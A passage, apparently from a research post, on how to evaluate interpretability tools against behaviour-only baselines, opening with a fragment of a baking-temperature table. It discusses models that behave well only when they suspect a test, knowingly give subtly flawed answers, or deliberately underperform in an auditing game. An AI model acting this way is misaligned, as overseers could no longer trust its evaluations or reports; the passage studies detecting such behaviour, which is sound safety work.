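|---|---|---|---|---|
| 450°F | 450°F | 450°F | High | High |
| 350°F | 450°F | 350°F | Low | High |

The tool reads the activations before the argument begins, and the task is to predict which copy will change its answer. A predictor with only the transcript has an AUROC of 0.5, because the conversations are identical up to that point. A tool that detects the topic of baking, or what the model currently treats as true, also scores 0.5. Only a tool that detects a lasting difference between the copies can score higher.

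That difference might still be a trace of the training documents, such as their style, so the team should repeat the test with copies that learned by imitating other models' answers. If the tool's score fell to chance, the tool had probably been detecting that trace. The experiment would show which of the two states the tool detects, but it can't refute someone who thinks beliefs are fragmented and counts both states as beliefs.

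### Where behaviour gives no answer

All these proxies rely on cases where researchers can find the answer by observing a model's behaviour. In a comment on *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, one of the study's authors says that interpretability is most likely to be valuable where this is difficult. For example, a model might refrain from seriously harming someone only because it suspects a test. Researchers could check by making the test more realistic, but it is very hard to stage a convincing opportunity to kill a person. A model might also give answers with flaws that it knows about but that are too subtle for people to notice. If so, the proxies favour methods based on behaviour and provide little evidence about the cases where those methods fail.

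The author accepts that the study didn't test the strongest case for interpretability, but considers it a fair test because the tools could plausibly have helped. It often isn't obvious which feature of a prompt mattered, and a tool might have revealed, for instance, that the model was attending unusually strongly to an option's position in a list. The author therefore became less confident in the tools. Karvonen and colleagues also say that a failure to help with simple, checkable causes is not encouraging for behaviour that is harder to check.

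Researchers can also create cases where they can learn the answer from behaviour but the predictor cannot. To imitate subtle flaws, they could use mathematical proofs whose errors experts have already found, and choose a predictor too weak to spot those errors. The experts' findings would be the ground truth for the flaw, and researchers could test whether the model knew about it by offering a reward for finding mistakes and keeping the result from the predictor. To study whether a model suspects it is being tested, they could use minor misconduct, such as padding an expenses claim, for which a realistic setting is much easier to build. Sheshadri and colleagues mention an auditing game in which investigators who could only observe behaviour failed to identify models that were deliberately underperforming, so behaviour is already known to be a weak baseline for some planted faults.

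A developer would still have to assume that a tool which works on padded expenses also works on attempted murder. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that sophisticated behaviour may have clearer internal representations than a coding slip, so the tools might even work better on serious cases. Researchers can test part of this idea by sorting the behaviour they can check from simple to sophisticated, and measuring at each level how much a tool adds to what the transcript shows. If it adds more as the behaviour becomes more sophisticated, they have some reason to expect it to help with cases they can't check.
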